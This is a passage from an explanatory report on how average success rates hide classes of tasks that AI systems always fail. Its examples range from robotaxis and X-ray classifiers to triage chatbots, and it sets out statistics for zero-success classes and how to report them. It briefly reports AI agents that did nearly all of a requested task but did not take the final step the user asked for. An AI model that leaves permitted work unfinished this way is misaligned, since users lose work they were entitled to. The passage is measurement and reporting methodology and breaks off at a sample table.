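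Agents also stop when they should continue. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures. In seven of them, the user had asked the agent to place the order or submit the form, and it did nearly all the work but never pressed the last button. Those failures are mostly annoying, but they show why a test of whether agents stop when they should, like the robot exam described earlier, also needs tasks that the agent should finish, and a separate success rate for each kind of task.

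## Do hidden failures fall where harm is greatest?

An average success rate can hide harmless failures as easily as dangerous ones. Ten AI models failed to make a simulated body sit down, which hurt nobody, but Waymo's cars put children at risk when they passed stopped school buses. Hidden failures would be the ones that matter most only if AI systems did worse where failure does more harm.

### Why danger and failure might go together

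Dangerous situations are often rare, and a system that learns from examples learns least about situations with the fewest examples. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction zones. Road workers wear bright colours so that drivers will see them, but those colours made them harder for this system to detect. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road.

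Tests tend to miss dangerous situations. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, gives the example of one car following another. At most speeds and distances nothing dramatic happens, so a tester who samples ordinary driving at random may run almost every test on a safe case.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues) calls real-world testing for rare, dangerous events prohibitively expensive and estimates their probability in simulation instead. Simulation is cheaper, but Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, points out that, like a closed test track, it tests only what somebody has thought of.

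Rarity can therefore make a system fail in a class of cases and also keep that failure from lowering the average.

### The collapsed-lung detector

The clearest measured example comes from medicine. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can kill a patient if untreated. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and a treated collapse is usually benign.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled every case of collapsed lung in the test set by whether the patient had a drain.

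| | All collapsed lungs | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of collapsed lungs in the test | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | not given | 90% | 60% |

The AUC is the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than a random one without, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing. The network had apparently learned to look partly for the treatment instead of the disease, so it did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

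The AUC figures are slightly inconsistent. If the researchers compared both groups with the same X-rays of people without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. They report 0.87 without explaining the difference, and may have used different comparison groups. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but later work supports its direction.

*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight newer image models on small collapsed lungs. The best model detected 97% of them when the image showed a drain. No model did better than guessing on images without a drain until the researchers trained it further, and the best then found only 72%. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found the same reliance on drains in two datasets, where it explained much of the gap in model performance between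 men and women.

Patients' sex is usually recorded, but the presence of a drain often isn't. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) concludes more generally that checking only the recorded groups often misses large gaps in performance.

The weakness may not be permanent. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, collapsed lungs were among the findings a commercial product detected best. But the 2019 network also had a good result for collapsed lungs as a whole.

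Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found poor performance on a class where errors hardly matter. A network that sorted X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal had an AUC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. That is about as low as the score for untreated collapsed lungs, but degenerative joint disease is rarely an unexpected finding and rarely causes sudden complications.

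### Emergencies that lack the usual signs

Severe cases can also be easier to recognize. In another experiment by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network detected 98.1% of hip fractures. It found all the moderately displaced fractures and 99.6% of the severely displaced ones, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

Chatbots show a similar pattern when they judge how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool. The tool was right in 93.0% of semi-urgent cases but only 48.4% of emergencies. In the other emergencies, it told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 128 responses, it never underrated textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. The failures involved an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, where the danger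 lay in how the illness was likely to progress.

The 48.4% comes from just those two scenarios, each written in two versions with 16 variations. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions to six other models. The models underrated 17% of the emergencies when they had to choose a letter, as in the original test, and 50% when they answered in their own words. All the free-text answers rated too low recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed below going to the emergency department. The test's format therefore accounts for much of the measured failure rate.

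A larger test found nearly the opposite of the original result. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) used 112 written cases. The chatbots chose the right level of urgency only 53% of the time, but they recognized 94.5% of emergencies. They did worst on cases that needed attention within a week, getting 19.6% right. The average makes the chatbots look more dangerous than they were, because 97% of all their errors were too cautious.

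But the emergencies they missed fit the pattern. The chatbots often identified that a patient was deteriorating badly, then recommended less urgent care because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not violent.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. They underrated the urgency of 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk cases. The rates for the other cases, calculated from the published counts, were 3%, 6% and 9%. Some of this difference arises because cases that belong in the lowest urgency category can't be underrated.

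How dangerous a case is, therefore, is on its own a poor predictor of whether these systems will fail. They do worse on dangerous cases that lack the sign they rely on, such as a chest drain, a visibly displaced bone or a stated plan for suicide.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Developers can look for such cases, fix them and test again. Koopman argues that this could stop helping much if the remaining dangers are numerous but individually very rare, a pattern called a heavy-tailed distribution.

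The 2018 talk compares two imaginary cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average and is tested for a billion miles, nearly four times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The cars differ only in how many kinds of surprise they can meet.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
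| Average sightings of each kind in testing | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds seen at least once | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those seen | Almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

Suppose there are $n$ kinds of surprise, each occurring once every $M$ miles on average. If engineers fix every kind they see during $T$ miles of testing, the expected rate of surprises per mile falls from $n/M$ to

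$$\frac{n}{M}\,e^{-T/M}.$$

For the first car, $T/M$ is 10, so the rate falls by more than 99.99%. For the second car, it is 0.01, so the rate falls by only 1%. Reporting a separate success rate for each kind of surprise would hardly help the second car's developers, because about 99% of those kinds never appeared in the test.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how closely real roads resemble the second case. Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. The calculation also treats each kind of surprise separately, although a car that learns to avoid a mattress in the road will probably avoid a sofa too. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an earlier version of the argument, Koopman accepts that generalizing from observed situations will help.

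But the calculation assumes that every fix works and causes no new problems. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the company's fix, and an earlier software update had caused some of the violations.

The argument is a good reason not to treat a long test record as proof that the dangerous cases are gone. But it does not show that unseen failures are worse than familiar ones, because it weights all unsafe surprises equally.

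Koopman sees remote assistance as the industry's practical answer to situations the software has never encountered, since a person can make sense of them. But the car has to detect that it needs help, and software that learns from examples tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

### The same error across a fleet

Unlike human drivers, cars running the same software tend to make the same mistakes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* says that replacing drivers with software moves human error from driving to coding, where a mistake can go unnoticed until a particular situation triggers it. Koopman adds that a human driver who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, but Waymo faced no apparent consequence from state regulators.

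Sharing software does not by itself increase the expected number of failures. If each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the expected number is ten whether the cars fail independently or all together. But if they all fail together, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 failures on the same day.

Simultaneous failures matter most when they do more harm together than they would separately. An ambulance can drive around one stranded robotaxi, but hundreds could block every route. A power cut that disrupts many cars also sends remote assistants a rush of requests. Shared software has an advantage too, because one successful update corrects every car, while each human driver has to learn separately.

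### Harmless failures and misplaced trust

Many classes with a success rate of zero do little harm because the system simply doesn't do the task. If a household robot never makes a pizza, its owner misses a meal and soon learns not to ask for one. Errors towards caution can also do little harm. ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 64.8% of non-urgent cases, but this was mostly an unnecessary doctor's appointment, and it sent none of these patients to the emergency department.

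Tasks that a system usually gets right could lead to more damage than tasks it usually gets wrong, if people stop checking them. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of task, but its supervisor expects this and catches 99% of the failures, so that 1% of cases end in an uncaught failure. If the system instead succeeds 90% of the time and the supervisor catches only half of its failures, 5% of cases do.

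Experiments support part of this argument. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people operated a flight simulator while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. For some, the system's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. People were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability was constant.

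How well people catch failures also depends on how reliable the automation is. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though they still caught fewer than when they did the task by hand. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) reviews a study by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid performed worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed 55% of the events that it failed to flag, and almost always followed its wrong instructions.

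People can also trust machines too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found underreliance on AI to be more common than overreliance. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless and react strongly to mistakes. The findings of too much and too little trust may be compatible if people lose trust after errors they notice and keep it after errors they miss. Neither finding applies directly to a robotaxi, which has no driver to catch its mistakes.

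Even a total failure on one kind of problem can be hard to notice. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, imagine a model that is always right about arithmetic and multivariable calculus but always wrong about single-variable calculus. Someone who sees it solve the harder multivariable problems may well trust it with single-variable ones. A model that can do only arithmetic is less capable but may cause fewer errors, because its users know not to give it calculus problems.

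Vafa and colleagues also collected 18,972 judgements from people who saw how a model had answered one question and then predicted how it would do on another. They used these judgements to estimate which questions people would give to different models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on those questions than less capable ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident in them. GPT-4 is now old, but newer models can still fail without warning. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots rated their confidence as high for all 23 emergencies they missed.

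### Is total harm the right measure?

Someone who wants to minimize deaths and injuries should use an average weighted by severity, like the expected-harm formula. In that average, a class of cases that always fails gets no extra weight for failing every time. If a fleet prevents a hundred injuries and causes one by passing a school bus, fewer people get hurt.

Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing net statistical harm is only the starting point. One reason to agree is that the total doesn't show who gets hurt. Many people would object to a car that protects its passengers by putting schoolchildren at greater risk, even if the total number of injuries fell.

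In practice, calculating expected harm also requires figures for every class, and nobody has them for a hidden class. Total injuries can be counted directly once a system has driven far enough, but by then the rare failures have already hurt people. Anyone who wants to minimize total harm therefore has good reason to look for dangerous classes rather than ignore them.

### When the claim holds

The table gives one example for each combination of failure rate and severity.

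| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| **High failure rate** | All ten models failed to make a simulated body sit down. | A robot arm whirled around dangerously when the software sent it an infinite joint angle. |
| **Low failure rate** | ChatGPT Health misjudged 7% of semi-urgent cases. | Fifteen chatbots underrated 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies. |

The robot arm example comes from Koopman's 2018 talk. Ordinary use might never produce an infinite angle, so an average over normal tasks could easily miss the problem. Koopman's colleagues found such defects by deliberately feeding robots abnormal inputs. Once engineers know about this defect, they can have the software reject infinite values. The failures in psychiatric emergencies are harder to isolate because the chatbots handle most of these emergencies correctly.

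How much a hidden class matters also depends on its size. System A, for example, fails in 3% of ordinary cases and in every rare one. If rare cases make up 1% of the total, they cause more than half of the harm once a rare failure is about 3 times as bad as an ordinary one. The threshold rises to about 30 times as bad if rare cases make up 0.1% of the total, and about 300 times if they make up 0.01%.

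A factor of 300 is plausible when an ordinary failure causes a late arrival and a rare one can kill someone, but the factor must also account for rare failures that hurt nobody.

The claim is therefore strongest when a failure is severe enough to outweigh its rarity, the system acts instead of stopping, and nobody can catch the mistake. An untreated collapsed lung fits this description if no radiologist checks the X-ray. If one does, the danger depends largely on how much the radiologist trusts the software.

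## How many trials does it take to find a class that always fails?

A tester can miss a dangerous class in two ways. They may know about the class but have too few trials to judge it, or the class may never come up in the test. More trials help in both cases, but the two cases require very different numbers of them.

### Zero successes in ten trials

Suppose a robot fails all ten trials of a task. If its true success rate is $s$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this is $(1-s)^{10}$. At a rate of 50%, it would happen about once in a thousand, so 50% is hard to believe. At a rate of 20%, it would happen 11% of the time, which isn't unusual.

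Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting $(1-s)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $s$ gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate after $n$ trials without a success:

$$s_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten trials the limit is 26%, so the true success rate on each of the twelve BEHAVIOR tasks that A²-MEAS never completed could be that high. Each model in Embodied Agent Arena failed eight sitting tasks, and the limit for eight trials is 31%.

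| Trials, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate | Approximation, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. Some surgeons were reporting complication rates of zero, and the rule shows how high the true rate could still be.

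The usual error bar is useless here. With an average of zero, the formula in the first section gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that ten failures leave no uncertainty. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, recommends other formulas for success rates near 0 or 100%. One of them, the Wilson interval, runs from 0 to 28% for ten failures in ten trials, according to a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). Statistical software may give an upper limit of 31% instead. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that such software leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the interval. A rate can't be below zero, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence.

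These formulas all assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup or an operator. If someone knocks a camera out of place, the next ten failures may all have that one cause and so count as only one independent failure.

Repeating the same task can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example of 20 tasks run 20 times each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but accounting for there being only 20 tasks raises it to 7.3. Similarly, a hundred runs of one simulated school bus are good evidence about that simulation but much weaker evidence about school buses in general.

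### Showing that failures are rare

The formula also works with successes and failures swapped. After $n$ successes in a row, the upper limit on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, so it takes at least 299 successes in a row to show that a system fails less than 1% of the time.

Finding a class that always fails takes far fewer trials. If a system failed only 1% of the time, the chance of two failures in two trials would be one in 10,000. A tester usually doesn't need to know whether the success rate is exactly zero, because a car that drives past half of all stopped school buses is also unacceptable. Five failures in a row are good evidence that the success rate is below 50%.

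The 299-trial test can reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the maximum allowed, would complete the test without a failure only 22% of the time. The tester can permit one failure, but must then run 473 trials.

Few robot evaluations run close to this many trials. *RoboLab* (2026) describes a benchmark with ten trials per task, which leaves a margin of about 30 percentage points either way for a task with a success rate near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials for any conclusion about a single task. *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026) reports 50 trials per task on real robots and about 200 in simulation. If a robot failed all of them, the upper limits on its success rate would be 5.8% on real robots and 1.5% in simulation.

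Time is one obstacle to running enough trials. A BEHAVIOR trial averages 8.4 minutes, so running each of the 100 tasks 100 times would take 1,400 hours of simulated time.

### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organization RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) treat each mile as a trial. If $R$ is the chance of getting through a mile without a failure and $C$ is the desired confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is

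$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)} .$$

In the United States in 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
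|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for human drivers, per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no such event, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate a similar rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is for cars that really are 20% better and a test with an 80% chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release. They suggest adding simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot programmes, but expect some uncertainty to remain.

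A fleet of more than 100 cars would shorten the wait. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. Waymo's cars have already driven 271 million miles without a human driver, close to the target of 275 million. But that target applies only if nobody dies, and one death raises it to about 435 million. Waymo was also carrying passengers for much of that distance, so much of the evidence came after release.

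The number of test miles needed depends heavily on what the tester counts. Suppose a car meets one stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, as in the earlier example. Showing that it mishandles fewer than 1% of them would take 299 successes in a row, or about 3 million miles, which Waymo's fleet drove every week and a half in autumn 2025. If the car always failed, ten encounters, or about 100,000 miles, would be ample evidence. Counting deaths instead of failures to stop would take far more miles, because most of those failures hurt nobody. Counting failures to stop works only if someone records every encounter and whether the car stopped.

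### Which zeros are real?

Benchmarks test many classes at once, so some will show no successes by chance. If a robot had a true success rate of 20% on each of 100 tasks and tried each task ten times, it would fail every trial on about 11 of them, even though none of them is impossible for it.

BEHAVIOR's twelve zeros could have arisen in much the same way. Its tasks can't all have a success rate of 20%, because the robot completed eleven of them every time. But if the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, every score from 0 to 10 would be equally likely, so about nine tasks would show no successes and another nine would show ten. The actual numbers were twelve and eleven, so the scores alone are weak evidence that any task was impossible. Partial credit adds some evidence for the pizza and patio-cleaning tasks, where the robot never met any of the conditions.

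The confidence limits need adjusting too. A limit of 26% is right for one task chosen in advance. A simple way to be 95% confident about all 100 tasks together is to allow each limit only a 0.05% chance of being wrong, which raises the limit for ten failures to 53%.

The simplest remedy is to retest the tasks that failed every trial. Suppose five of 100 tasks are impossible and the other 95 each have a success rate of 20%. After ten trials per task, about 15 tasks would have no successes. After ten more trials of each of those 15, about six would still have none. Only the new trials should count, because the tester chose these tasks for their bad results in the first ten. Retesting the twelve BEHAVIOR tasks that had no successes would take 120 trials, compared with 1,000 for the whole benchmark. If the benchmark's true success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, nearly half of the twelve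 would succeed at least once in the retest.

To save money, some evaluations stop testing a question once the model's results on it are consistent and run more trials on questions with mixed results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes one such method. A question the model fails every time has consistent results, so it may get few trials, which leaves only a loose upper limit on the model's success rate.

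Chance can also make a class appear to fail when an analyst checks many possible explanations for a system's errors. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested a safeguard against this in *Measurement Under Selection*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of 160 questions about linked tables, and it answered 102 correctly. They split the questions in half. In the first half, they compared error rates for questions with and without each of ten properties, and shuffled the properties at random to see how large a difference chance could produce. A property that passed this test also had to show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction in the other half.

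Six properties survived, and five of them related to questions that needed a long chain of lookups. The model got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. No property survived on samples from two public benchmarks.

In simulations with no real pattern, one setup with 41 candidate properties produced at least one false finding 23% of the time before the second check and 8.5% after it. But the procedure also misses real differences. When one group's error rate was 15 points higher, the procedure confirmed the difference in fewer than 10% of simulations. The difference had to be roughly 36 to 47 points for the procedure to confirm it in 80% of simulations.

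A class that always fails in an otherwise good system would easily exceed that. The greater danger is that the class never gets tested. Repantis and colleagues excluded one property because only nine of 150 questions lacked it, too few for a reliable comparison. Any minimum group size will exclude rare classes, whatever their success rate.

### Sharing information between classes

Statistical models can make better use of a few trials by combining them with results from other classes. Partial pooling does this by estimating each class's success rate as a compromise between its own rate and the overall average. The fewer trials a class has, the more its estimate is pulled towards the average.

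A common version assumes that success rates across classes follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A class with $y$ successes in $n$ trials then gets the estimate

$$\frac{\alpha + y}{\alpha + \beta + n} .$$

The effect is the same as adding $\alpha$ imaginary successes and $\beta$ imaginary failures to every class.

Tironi and colleagues fitted such curves to language models' results from five attempts per question, then used the curves to predict measures of repeated success over 60 attempts. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when they calculated each question separately. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a different statistical model to share information between groups of people, and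 reports large gains in accuracy even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

The same pull can badly distort the estimate for a class that always fails. If most classes succeed about 96% of the time, $\alpha$ might be 24 and $\beta$ might be 1. A class that failed all ten of its trials would then get an estimated success rate of 24/35, or 69%. Even after 100 straight failures, the estimate would be 19%.

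A single beta curve gives no task a success rate of exactly zero, so it wrongly implies that with enough attempts the system would solve every task, even those it cannot do. A model with a separate group for those tasks would do better, if the data are good enough to reveal the group. Tironi and colleagues allowed up to four overlapping curves, but under their selection rule they used only one in 95% of cases.

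Drug trials have a similar problem when a treatment works overall but not for one group of patients. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*. The simulated drug cut the rate of disease progression or death by about a third overall but did nothing for a subgroup that made up 30% of patients. The estimates for that subgroup were right on average without pooling across subgroups, but with pooling the drug typically appeared to cut the subgroup's rate by 9% to 21%, depending on the model.

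Yet pooling was better at picking out the subgroup. That subgroup had the worst estimate of all 25 in 63% to 67% of simulations with pooling and in 51% without, because pooling stops small groups from coming last by chance. The improvement depends heavily on the model. In an earlier study of the same scenario, *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), one kind of pooling found the right subgroup 20% of the time, while a kind that shrinks small differences but leaves large ones mostly unchanged found it 65% of the time.

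A tester can therefore use pooled estimates to decide which classes to retest, but should judge a suspected zero on its own trials.

Upper limits can mislead people who treat them as estimates. Suppose a system passes 100 trials in each of 100 equally common classes. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3% for each class, and averaging those limits suggests the system might fail 3% of the time overall. But the system has passed all 10,000 trials, so the limit on its overall failure rate is 0.03%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using everything known about a risk to estimate it candidly, because deliberately cautious figures can lead to worse decisions later.

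### When the class never comes up

None of these methods helps with a class that has no trials. If a class makes up a share $w$ of all cases, the chance that it is missing from $N$ random cases is $(1-w)^N$. A class with a 0.1% share has a 37% chance of being missing from 1,000 random cases. A tester would need 2,995 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 10,000 to see it ten times on average.

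Seeing the class fail once may not help much. In 1,000 cases, a system that fails 3% of ordinary cases would have about 30 ordinary failures, and nothing would set the one from this class apart from them.

A tester who already suspects the class can find the failure in far fewer trials by sampling it deliberately. The table compares two ways of using 1,000 trials to test a system that succeeds in 97% of ordinary cases and never in the rare class.

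| | Random cases | Half from the rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Expected trials in the rare class | 1 | 500 |
| Raw success rate | 96.9% | 48.5% |
| Success rate after weighting | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Margin of error, 95% confidence | ±1.1 points | ±1.5 points |
| Upper limit on success in the rare class | 95%, if it appears once | 0.6% |

To estimate the real-world average, the tester weights each trial by its class's share in use divided by that class's share in the test. Here an ordinary trial counts 99.9/50, or 1.998, and a rare one counts 0.1/50, or 0.002. Testing the rare class takes fewer than half the trials. With 100 rare trials and 900 ordinary ones, the margin of error stays at about 1.1 points and the upper limit for the rare class is still only 3%.

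The weights depend on each class's exposure share, and for many classes nobody has measured it. An error in this share can badly distort an estimate of expected harm while barely changing the average. If the rare class makes up 1% of cases instead of 0.1%, the average falls only from 96.9% to 96.0%, but the expected harm from that class is ten times as high.

Deliberate trials also have to resemble real conditions. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses in Austin after the company's parking-lot test. A staged test may leave out whatever makes the system fail, such as other traffic.

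### Finding classes that nobody has named

A tester can't deliberately sample a class that nobody has thought of. One approach is to collect a system's errors and use software to look for groups among them. Researchers usually check such methods on data where they already know the failing groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for instance, takes the ten examples that best fit a discovered group and counts how many belong to the known group. A good score shows that a method can recover groups that people have already identified, which may be easier than finding new ones.

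Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) went further in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, using the groups they found to improve a robot. Their method has three steps:

1. A vision-language model takes selected frames from the recording of a failure and writes down a likely cause.
2. A language model sorts the causes into named groups. It does this several times with different instructions, then merges the results.
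3. The language model assigns each failure to the groups that fit it, or marks it as an outlier.

Gupta and colleagues first tried the method on kitchen robots, for which experts had already defined eight kinds of failure. According to an AI judge, the method's explanations agreed with the experts' for 76% of 100 simulated failures and 57% of 30 real ones. The method's groups covered all eight kinds.

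They also recorded collisions of a simulated robot in an office building. The method found groups such as collisions with thin protruding objects and with featureless walls. Extra training data collected in places with these features cut the robot's failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same amount of data collected evenly around the building cut it only to 34%. This is good evidence that the groups reflected real weaknesses, though it comes from one simulated robot.

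Like California's disengagement reports, the method covers only failures, so it cannot show how often the robot gets past a glass door safely. Gupta and colleagues also warn that the model may produce plausible but wrong explanations. For driving, they used 1,500 dashcam videos from cars with human drivers because no failure logs from self-driving cars were public.

Automated search looks for failures instead of waiting for them to accumulate. A program varies simulator conditions, such as the lighting or a pedestrian's position, and keeps moving towards the settings that make the system fail. It can find rare combinations quickly, but Gupta and colleagues note that it usually adjusts only predefined settings, and a person then has to work out what the failures have in common. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes a way to automate part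 of that work. The method varies many conditions at once and estimates which are most strongly associated with failure.

A search aimed at failures also says nothing about how common they are in use. The tester still needs exposure shares from somewhere else.

Incident reports can reveal classes of failure that testers probably would never have thought to simulate, such as a car that stops correctly for a school bus and then drives past it to get out of its way. But these reports come after people have been at risk, and they depend on someone noticing the failure.

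## How should an evaluation report show the tasks a system cannot do?

Testers who find a class of tasks that the system fails still have to report it, and a published average will hide it again. Researchers who study bias in AI met this problem early, because a system can fail one group of people badly and still have high average accuracy.

### How the practice developed

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify photographs of faces as male or female. One of them, Face++, is the program with 90% accuracy described in the first section. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table gives error rates in percent.

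| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but between 61% and 72% of each program's errors. A breakdown by skin type or sex alone would have understated the error rate for this group. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people and 21.3% of women, but 34.5% of darker-skinned women.

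Older test sets would have made the failures harder to see. In IJB-A, a collection of faces released by the US government, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. If each group's error rate had stayed the same, Face++ would have had an overall error rate of about 3.3% on IJB-A's mix of people.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page summary with each model. A model card breaks results down by group, by equipment such as the camera, and by surroundings such as the lighting, with confidence intervals where possible. Developers also list the factors likely to affect performance and the factors they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. An example card for a smile detector gives results by age and sex and includes a warning that the results do not cover race or skin type.

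In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) distinguish evaluations that break down results to test a hypothesis chosen in advance from those that do so to search for differences. They consider most well-known examples to be searches. A search can reveal a class of tasks that the system fails, but confirming the failure requires a new test.

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues called for researchers to break down results by any feature of a problem that affects performance, including features unrelated to groups of people. They also asked researchers to publish the result of every test case, so that readers can group the cases in ways the researchers never considered. In one of their examples, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but it missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital comparing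 only overall accuracy would not know about these misses.

### What belongs beside the average

The table lists what a report needs besides its average, and the main weakness of each item.

| Item | What it tells readers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in each class, with the number of trials and an interval | Where the system fails, and how strong the evidence is | Among many small classes, some will look bad by chance |
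| Number and names of zero-success classes | What the system has never managed to do | The test may be at fault, or there may have been too few trials |
| Worst class | How bad performance gets | The answer changes with how the tester draws the classes |
| Severity of a failure in each class | Which failures to look at first | The ratings are often guesses |
| Weight of each task in the average | Whether the average reflects actual use | Equal weights look neutral but are also a choice |
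| Classes not tested | Where the report contains no evidence | Nobody can list a class that nobody has thought of |

A success rate of 0% on a type of task is especially easy to misread. Princeton University's test software once lacked a component that its agent needed to work with Excel files, so the agent failed every task that involved them. A report of 0% on spreadsheets would have been accurate, but readers would have blamed the agent. It helps to state whether a person or another system has completed the task with the same tools.

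For classes where the system nearly always succeeds, the failure rate is easier to understand than the success rate. Barocas and colleagues quote a warning from NIST's tests of face recognition about a "high-nineties" effect, in which readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100. An increase in the success rate from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, though it looks trivial.

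If a developer deletes a failing class from the benchmark, its zero disappears from the results and the average rises. Readers can see what happened only if the report still lists the class as untested.

### A sample report

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* gives enough detail about A²-MEAS, a household robot system, for an outsider to write such a report, which would fit on one page.

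**A²-MEAS, complete system, on the public tasks of BEHAVIOR 2026**

| | |
|---|---|
| Average success rate | 45.4% (454 of 1,000 trials; 95% interval 42.3% to 48.5%) |
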